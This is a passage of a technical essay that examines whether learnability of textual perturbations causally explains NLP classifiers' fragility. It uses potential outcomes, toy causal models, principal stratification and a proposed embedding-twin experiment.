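Random characters are the most harmful perturbation by output divergence but the third most harmful by negative log-likelihood. The two measures rank perturbations similarly at 5% noise, with a rank correlation of 0.89, but the correlation falls to 0.49 at 30% noise and 0.14 at 50%. Learnability could therefore correlate strongly with damage on one measure and weakly on the other. The 2022 study avoided choosing between these measures by using classification accuracy, but a replication on models that generate text would have to choose.

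Measures of internal change also give conflicting results. Random characters and typos moved GPT-2's representations furthest from the clean ones on one standard measure of similarity. But random tokens produced the largest increase in intrinsic dimension, an estimate of how many independent directions the representations vary in, while random characters and typos lowered it in the early layers. Tokenisation may explain part of the first result. Typos change the number of tokens, so the fortieth token of the noisy text may belong to a different word from the fortieth token of the clean text. Chan and colleagues caution that their similarity scores mix this mismatch with real changes in representation.

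Their cleanest comparison avoids that problem and also keeps the number of edits equal. They replaced tokens at the same positions, either at random or with tokens chosen to confuse the model. With 30% noise, the chosen tokens raised GPT-2's negative log-likelihood to 11.03, compared with 8.52 for the random ones. The chosen tokens also moved its representations further from the clean ones, so in this case a larger shift did accompany greater damage. It is unknown whether GPT-2 would also learn to recognise the chosen tokens from fewer examples.

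## Causal theory: what the random labels show and what a claim about fragility needs

Contrastive training, adapters and erasure each change several properties of a model at once, so their effects on robustness reveal little about learnability until we define what it means to change learnability alone. Causal theory provides the terms for that definition. *Interpreting the Robustness of Neural NLP Models to Textual Perturbations* already applies causal theory, but to a different question from the one about fragility.

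| | Learnability procedure | Claim about fragility |
|---|---|---|
| Unit | One test text | One model–perturbation pair |
| Treatment | Perturbing the text | Raising the learnability of the perturbation for the model |
| Outcome | Whether the model gives the text its random label | Accuracy lost by a classifier trained on clean text |
| Who sets the treatment | The experimenter | Nobody |

### The proof for the random labels

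For a test text *i*, let *Yᵢ*(0) be 1 if the trained model gives the clean text its random label and 0 if it does not. Let *Yᵢ*(1) be the same for the perturbed text. The effect of the perturbation on that text is *Yᵢ*(1) − *Yᵢ*(0), which is 1 if the perturbation turns a wrong answer into a right one, −1 if it does the reverse, and 0 if nothing changes. The average over texts is

E[*Y*(1)] − E[*Y*(0)] = P(correct | perturbed) − P(correct | clean) = *A\**(*p*) − *A*(*p*).

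The right-hand side is the definition of learnability at *p*, so learnability is an average treatment effect.

Zhang and colleagues justify assigning labels by coin toss in the same terms. Suppose the experimenter kept the sentiment labels and put only the positive reviews into leet. The wording of a review would then be a confounder, because it would influence both the model's answer and, through the label, whether the review was in leet. Random labels remove this confounding because wording no longer influences which reviews are put into leet.

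The argument is sound, but it depends less on randomisation than a medical trial does. A model can be given both versions of the same review, whereas a person in a breakfast trial can't go through both conditions. Once a model is trained, the difference between its answers to the two versions is an effect of the perturbation, whatever labels it was trained on. The random labels matter during training, because they keep the model from learning to rely on sentiment words instead of leet.

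One step of the published proof also needs a correction, because learnability is the average effect on correctness only among texts labelled 1. Zhang and colleagues leave out the other half, labelled 0, on the grounds that these texts stay clean and so have an effect of zero. But the effect on a text is the change that would follow if someone perturbed it, whether or not anyone does. In the invented example with a learnability of 0.80, the model answers 1 for 92% of leet reviews and 12% of clean ones. Leet would therefore lower its accuracy on reviews labelled 0 from 88% to 8%, an effect of −0.80, and the average over all reviews would be zero. Defining the outcome as "the model answers 1" removes the problem, because the effect is then 0.80 in both halves.

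The same derivation, with the sentiment label in place of the random one, shows that robustness is also an average treatment effect. The 2022 study therefore measured two causal effects for each of its 32 pairs and then correlated them. That correlation does not show that one effect causes the other, even though each is itself causal. For example, trials might establish that a drug lowers blood pressure and causes headaches, and both effects might be larger in the same hospitals because those hospitals prescribe a higher dose. This pattern would not show that low blood pressure causes the headaches.

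Zhang and colleagues acknowledge this in their discussion, writing that the work "has not established that the relationship between learnability and robustness is causal". Elsewhere, though, they call learnability a "common cause" of robustness and of the gain from data augmentation, which assumes that the relationship is causal.

### A correlation without an effect

In the simplest rival to the claim, the strength of a perturbation (*S*) affects both its learnability (*L*) and the classifier's robustness to it (*R*). A causal diagram of this rival has arrows from *S* to *L* and from *S* to *R*. The dispute is over whether there is also an arrow from *L* to *R*.

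Suppose there is not, and that

*L* = *S* + *e*₁

*R* = −*S* + *e*₂,

where *S* has a variance of 1 and the noise terms *e*₁ and *e*₂ are independent with a variance of 0.5 each. *L* and *R* then both have a variance of 1.5, their covariance is −1, and their correlation is −1/1.5 = −0.67. If all the variables are normally distributed, the rank correlation is −0.65, which is almost exactly the −0.643 that Zhang and colleagues found on IMDB.

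In this model, observed pairs whose learnability is one unit higher are on average 0.67 units less robust. An intervention replaces the first equation with *L* = *ℓ*, a value the experimenter chooses, and leaves the second unchanged. Since *L* does not appear in the second equation, the mean of *R* is then zero whatever *ℓ* is.

Now suppose instead that the arrow exists, with

*L* = *S* + *e*₁

*R* = −⅔*L* + *e*₃,

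where *e*₃ has a variance of 5/6. The variances and the correlation are the same as before, and with normal variables so is everything else about the joint distribution of *L* and *R*. But here raising *L* by one unit lowers *R* by 0.67. A million more model–perturbation pairs would not help to distinguish the two models if the experimenter recorded only learnability and robustness.

Recording strength would help, but the measurement has to be accurate. Among pairs of equal strength, *L* and *R* have a correlation of zero in the model without the arrow and −0.46 in the model with it. If the experimenter measures strength with an error of variance 0.5, adjusting for the measured value in the model without the arrow still leaves a correlation of −0.40, which could easily be mistaken for a real effect. The number of altered letters is probably an error-prone measure of strength, so a correlation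 that remains after adjusting for it would be weak evidence for the claim.

A missing correlation would not rule out a causal effect either. Eisenstein (2022), in *Informativeness and Invariance*, used a toy grammar to show that a word can correlate with a label even if changing the word would not change the label, and can be uncorrelated with the label even if changing the word would change it. Here, high model quality might raise both learnability and robustness, and so hide a harmful effect of learnability in comparisons between models.

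### The score belongs to another model

A more basic difficulty is that learnability and robustness are measured on separately trained networks, so nothing that happens to one network can affect the other. If the experimenter cut the learnability runs short, every perturbation would get a lower learnability score, but the sentiment classifier would be as fragile as before.

Learnability can therefore at most be a proxy for some property that both networks inherit from their shared design and starting point. The obvious candidate is how distinctly the representation encodes the perturbation. A distinct encoding would make the perturbation easy for one network to learn and would also disturb the other network's answers. The causal claim would then be about how distinct the encoding is, and the learnability score would only be an indicator of that.

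Not everything that raises the score can play this role. Take 100 perturbations, each of which replaces the same words in a review with its own nonsense string, and add one more that picks one of the 100 strings at random for each review. Suppose a classifier loses between 2 and 20 points to the individual perturbations, and 8 points on average. Then its expected loss to the mixture is exactly 8 points, because it classifies each review separately and has no information about the strings in the others. Yet the mixture should be harder to learn. At *p* = 0.01 in IMDB, the training set would contain about 125 perturbed reviews, with roughly one example of each string instead of 125 examples of the same one. (If the model represents all nonsense strings alike, it might learn the mixture just as fast.)

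A mark that stays the same from text to text is easier to learn, but its consistency doesn't affect the expected damage. If learnability contributes to fragility, it must do so through what the mark does within a single text.

### Robustness as invariance

The outcome needs a sharper definition as well. Veitch, D'Amour and colleagues (2021), in *Counterfactual Invariance to Spurious Correlations*, define the property that people usually have in mind when they want a model to ignore something. Let *Z* be a variable that should not influence the prediction, such as whether a review is in leet, and let *X*(*z*) be the text as it would have been if *Z* had been *z* and all else had stayed the same. Counterfactual invariance means that the predictor *f* gives the same answer whichever value *Z* takes:

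*f*(*X*(*z*)) = *f*(*X*(*z′*)) for all values *z* and *z′*,

except in cases of probability zero.

This is stricter than a robustness of zero, because changes in opposite directions cancel out in a difference of accuracies. For example, a classifier might label 92 of 100 clean reviews correctly, and 88 of the same reviews with typing errors. It may have changed its answer on only 4 reviews, or on as many as 20, if it got 12 wrong that it had got right and 8 right that it had got wrong. The share of changed answers is therefore a useful second outcome, and recording it takes no extra work.

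Veitch and colleagues are mainly concerned with cases in which nobody can produce the second version of a text. For example, it is hard to automate rewriting a review so that only its sentiment changes. They therefore derive patterns that an invariant predictor must show in ordinary data. The pattern depends on the direction of causation. If the label causes the text, as when a viewer's opinion of a film shapes the review, the prediction must be independent of *Z* among texts with the same label. If the text causes the label, as when readers vote on whether a review is helpful, and a common cause links *Z* and the label, the prediction must be independent of *Z* overall. These patterns are necessary but not sufficient for invariance, because they concern distributions rather than individual texts. With typing errors or leet, an experimenter can generate both versions of each review and compare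 the predictions directly.

Lowering learnability would guarantee invariance if it made the model's representations of clean and perturbed texts identical, but not if it only reduced the difference between them. Identical representations are not necessary, because the definition of invariance concerns only the output, which can stay the same while the model's internal states still encode the perturbation.

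### What a causal reading requires

A study that set out to show that learnable perturbations are damaging because they are learnable would need six things.

1. A defined way to change how distinctly a model marks a perturbation. Without one, "if learnability were lower" has no clear meaning.
2. Perturbation strength, clean accuracy and the task content of the text held fixed. Otherwise a change in damage may come from lost words or from a worse classifier.
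3. Matched perturbations that differ only in learnability. Leet and typing errors differ in too many other ways.
4. Many perturbations and several models, with an analysis that takes account of which results share a perturbation or a model.
5. A predicted effect size. A tiny effect could be real and still explain almost none of the correlation.
6. A check on the proposed path from the mark to the wrong answer.

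The first two requirements are the hardest to meet together. *Causal Inference in Natural Language Processing* (Feder, Keith and colleagues, 2022) sets out three standard assumptions behind an estimated effect. Ignorability means that treatment assignment is independent of how the units would respond to the treatment. Positivity means that every unit could have received either treatment. Consistency means that the treatment has no hidden versions with different effects. Random assignment secures ignorability and positivity, but not consistency. In the paper's example, a forum randomly gives posts a female or a male icon to test whether the icon affects the number of likes. If red and blue female icons had different effects and nobody recorded the color, consistency would fail even though the icons were assigned at random.

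"Lower learnability" likewise covers several different interventions. An experimenter could replace fewer letters, show the model leet during pretraining, or pull the representations of clean and leet reviews together. Suppose each of these lowers average learnability by 0.5, and robustness improves by 9, 6 and 1 points respectively (invented figures). Lowering learnability by 0.5 then has no single effect. Replacing fewer letters also preserves more of the review, and exposure to leet also teaches the model what leet words mean. Even a perfectly randomised comparison would estimate the effect of the whole intervention, including these side effects. If several quite different interventions gave about the same improvement per unit reduction in learnability, the causal reading would be far more credible, because they would be unlikely to share the same side effects.

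A failed intervention can be just as ambiguous. Jiang, Neyshabur and colleagues (2019), in *Fantastic Generalization Measures and Where to Find Them*, discuss adding a measure to the training objective to see whether improving the measure improves the model. They explain that a null result would be inconclusive. The extra term can make training harder, so that the measure never improves, or ordinary training may already control the measure, so that the extra term adds nothing. If a contrastive penalty left robustness unchanged, either explanation could apply, unless the experimenter had also measured learnability before and after.

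### A feasible experiment

An experimenter with an open-weight model can vary how distinct a mark is while keeping the lost words the same, by adding new tokens and freely choosing their embeddings (the numbers that represent each token).

1. Take ten pretrained models and a list of fifty common neutral words, such as "table" and "often". Give each word a twin, which is a new token with the same embedding.
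2. Pick a random direction and turn the embeddings of all fifty twins towards it by 0°, 20°, 40° or 60°, keeping their lengths unchanged. At 0° a twin is indistinguishable from the ordinary word. As the angle grows, the twins share an increasingly distinct mark. Repeat this with twelve random directions.
3. Choose 5% of the words in each review at random and replace them with randomly chosen twins. Do the same with 20% of the words. Use the same positions and the same twins at every angle. Have people read a sample with the missing words blanked out, to make sure that the sentiment is still clear.
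4. Measure learnability for every combination at a single value of *p*, chosen in advance with an eleventh model that plays no further part.
5. Train sentiment classifiers on clean reviews, from five random seeds per model, and record their loss of accuracy and the share of changed answers on the perturbed test reviews. The twins never occur in clean reviews, so training leaves their embeddings alone, provided that the experimenter exempts them from weight decay, a routine shrinking of all weights.
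6. At 60°, find the direction in the classifier's last layer that separates the marked reviews from the same reviews at 0°. Erase it, and compare the result with erasing random directions.

At 0° the choice of direction makes no difference, so each model needs 37 learnability runs for each share of replaced words (one at 0° and one for each of the twelve directions at each of the three larger angles). That makes 740 runs for ten models, plus 50 for the classifiers. The 2022 study's full design takes a similar number, 768 learnability runs for one dataset with three seeds.

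To predict the effect size, the experimenter would also measure the eight natural perturbations on the same ten models at the same *p*, which takes another 80 runs. Suppose that, within a model, each additional 0.1 of learnability is associated with losing 2 more points of accuracy, and that turning the twins from 0° to 60° raises learnability by 0.4. If the mark accounts for the whole relation, the turn should increase the accuracy loss by 8 points.

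| Change | The mark does the damage | Strength drives both | Both contribute |
|---|---|---|---|
| Turn from 0° to 60°, same words replaced | About 8 more points lost | No further loss | Between 0 and 8 more points lost |
| Replace 20% of words instead of 5%, at 0° | Further loss only in proportion to any rise in learnability | Clear further loss | Clear further loss |
| Erase the mark's direction at 60° | Recovers about 8 points | Recovers nothing | Recovers what the turn had cost |

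Only some random directions will happen to overlap with what a classifier uses for sentiment. If the effect of the turn varied between directions with a standard deviation of 4 points, twelve directions would give a standard error of about 1.2 points. That would easily distinguish an effect of 8 points from zero, but not from 6 points. The analysis should let the effect differ by model as well as by direction, because the 370 combinations at each share of replaced words are far from independent.

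The design meets the second requirement almost automatically. The same classifier is tested at every angle, so its clean accuracy cannot differ between them, and the same words are missing from the same places. The experiment could still fail uninformatively if learnability did not rise with the angle, because the intervention would not have worked and the result would have no bearing on the claim. It would fail informatively if the turn did harm but erasing the mark's direction did not undo it. The likelier explanation would then be that the damage came by another path, with strange embeddings disrupting how the model processes the neighbouring words.

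A positive result would also be limited, because it would show only that a distinct mark can damage a classifier trained on clean text. Typing errors probably do not push every review in one common direction, so the mark might contribute less to the damage they cause than to the damage the twins cause.

### What principal stratification solves

Zhang and colleagues suggest exploring causation by stratifying real data. Stratifying ordinarily means grouping units by something that was fixed before the treatment and comparing units within each group. For instance, one could group perturbations by the share of words they alter and correlate learnability with robustness within each group. This would help to the extent that the groups capture the confounder, but with eight perturbations, each group would contain few to compare.

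The work they cite, Frangakis and Rubin's *Principal Stratification in Causal Inference* (2002), has a different purpose, which is to deal with variables that the treatment itself affects. Sorting units by the observed value of such a variable does not generally yield causal effects, because units that reach the same value under different treatments may be different kinds of unit. Frangakis and Rubin instead sort units by the pair of values that the variable would take with and without the treatment. The treatment cannot change which pair a unit has, so the pair can be used like age or any other trait fixed before treatment.

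*Bayesian Causal Methods for Environmental Accountability Studies with Heterogeneous Effects* gives an example from air pollution. Under a 2005 revision of air-quality standards, counties with too much fine-particle pollution had to draw up plans to reduce it. The treatment *T* is this designation, the intermediate variable *P* is the change in pollution, and the outcome *Y* is the change in mortality. The effect within a stratum is

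E[*Y*(1) − *Y*(0) | *P*(0), *P*(1)].

One stratum contains the counties where designation would reduce pollution, and another contains those where it would not change pollution. If designation lowers mortality only in the first stratum, cleaner air is a plausible reason.

For fragility, the treatment could be contrastive training, the intermediate variable learnability, and the outcome robustness. Suppose, again with invented figures, that robustness improves by 6 points in pairs whose learnability would fall and by 5 points in pairs whose learnability would not change. Most of the improvement then does not depend on a fall in learnability. Figures of 6 and 0 would fit the causal claim but not prove it, because the pairs whose learnability falls might also be those in which the model benefits most from training on the perturbation.

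Researchers who study counties or patients can rarely tell which stratum a unit belongs to, because they see only one of its two values. An experimenter can measure both values for a pretrained model by copying it, giving contrastive training to one copy, training the other without it, and measuring learnability in each. Apart from noise between training runs, these measurements show which stratum the model belongs to.

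But the method estimates an effect of contrastive training and does not show what would happen if someone set learnability itself. Pearl (2011), in *Principal Stratification*, criticises the approach for avoiding that kind of question. Frangakis and Rubin avoid it because the studies they consider do not directly control the intermediate variable. Pearl replies that anyone interested in mechanisms has to treat the intermediate variable as a possible cause, whether or not current technology can manipulate it. He also points out that a direct effect defined through strata uses only units whose intermediate variable did not change, so it ignores every unit in which the treatment works both directly and indirectly. Dawid and Didelez (2012), in *Imagine a Can Opener*, extend the criticism and conclude that such analyses are meaningful only in rare cases of strong functional dependence.

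The part of this debate closest to fragility concerns surrogate endpoints. A surrogate is a quick measurement, such as a tumour's size, that stands in for an outcome that takes longer to observe, such as survival. *Hard, harder, hardest* describes how to judge a surrogate using Frangakis and Rubin's strata. If the surrogate is good, the treatment should have little or no effect on the outcome in patients whose surrogate it does not change, and some effect in the others. Pearl objects that this criterion covers only what happened in the original trial. Correlation is enough for prediction as long as conditions stay the same, so a useful surrogate has to keep predicting the outcome under new interventions.

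The proposal to make models more robust by lowering learnability treats learnability as a surrogate for fragility. The correlation of −0.643 comes from pairs on which nobody had intervened. Pearl's condition concerns whether that correlation would persist among models trained specifically to have low learnability, and the toy model without the arrow shows how it might not.

### Tests borrowed from research on generalisation

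Researchers have proposed dozens of measures, such as the size of a network's weights, to explain why some networks have a larger generalisation gap than others. This gap is the difference between a network's error on new data and its error on the training data. As with learnability, most of the evidence for these measures was correlational.

Jiang and colleagues trained more than 10,000 image classifiers and compared over 40 such measures. They varied seven settings, including depth and learning rate. A setting might change both the measure and the gap even if neither affects the other. To reduce this problem, they calculated rank correlations only among networks that differed in a single setting, then averaged the results. They give the example of an imaginary measure that tracks a network's depth perfectly but is otherwise random. Its rank correlation with the gap would be 0.362 across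 all the networks, but only 0.11 under the stricter calculation.

Learnability may track a perturbation's strength, as that measure tracks depth. The corresponding test would build families of perturbations, each varying only one property, such as the share of letters replaced, the choice of replacement characters, or their position in the word, and calculate the correlation between learnability and damage within each family. If learnability predicts damage only in the family that varies the share of letters replaced, it is probably just tracking strength.

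Averages can still hide failures, as Dziugaite, Drouin and colleagues (2020), in *In Search of Robust Measures of Generalization*, point out. They argue that a theory is only as good as its worst prediction within its intended scope. They took pairs of networks that differed in one setting and checked whether each of 24 measures correctly predicted which network had the larger gap. Adapted to learnability, where the prediction is that robustness falls as learnability rises, their score is

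sign-error = ½ E[1 + sgn(Δ*L*) · sgn(Δ*R*)],

where Δ*L* and Δ*R* are the differences in learnability and robustness between two matched cases, and sgn is 1 for a positive number and −1 for a negative one. A score of 0 means that every prediction is right, 0.5 is no better than a coin toss, and 1 means that every prediction is wrong.

Each of the 24 measures, including those that did well on average, had a sign-error of 1 for at least one specific change of setting. The IMDB correlation corresponds to an average sign-error of about 0.27. That average could come from ten kinds of comparison with similar sign-errors, or from nine with a sign-error of 0.19 and one in which the claim is always wrong. The second case would be more informative because the kind of comparison that fails might reveal the confounder.

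Dziugaite and colleagues also discarded comparisons in which the two gaps differed by less than the noise between training runs. For changes in network width, this left only 328 of 4,000 comparisons. Several of the natural perturbations may do such similar damage that their order is mostly noise, and the same filter would remove comparisons between them from the score.

Their simplest example is a real case of the toy model without the arrow. A linear classifier labels a text by the sign of *w·h*, so multiplying all its weights by ten changes none of its answers. Yet a standard bound on its error depends on the size of the weights. The bound can be informative after ordinary training, because the data influence both the weights and the error, but it stops being informative once someone rescales the weights by hand.

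Jiang and colleagues also tried to detect causal links directly, by testing whether a measure still carried information about the gap after controlling for up to two settings. Dziugaite and colleagues object that any of the other settings could still be a confounder. But controlling for all of them would leave no variation to analyse. Adjusting the 2022 correlations for every candidate confounder would have the same problem.

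More recently, Zhang and Louis (2025) argued in *Position* that researchers should check whether a measure is stable under small changes in training that barely affect the network's performance. Many measures are not. One widely used measure, the path norm, was around 10⁵ for a ResNet-50 trained on small data samples with one standard optimiser and around 10⁻¹ with another at the same learning rate, although test error was much the same. Lowering the second optimiser's learning rate to a tenth raised the path norm to between 10⁵ and 10⁶.

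The same check on learnability would take only 64 training runs, enough to measure 32 pairs at a single *p* with two optimisers. If the perturbations' ranking changed with the optimiser while the classifiers' robustness stayed the same, the learnability score would depend more on how the experimenter trains the model than on how clearly the model distinguishes the perturbation.
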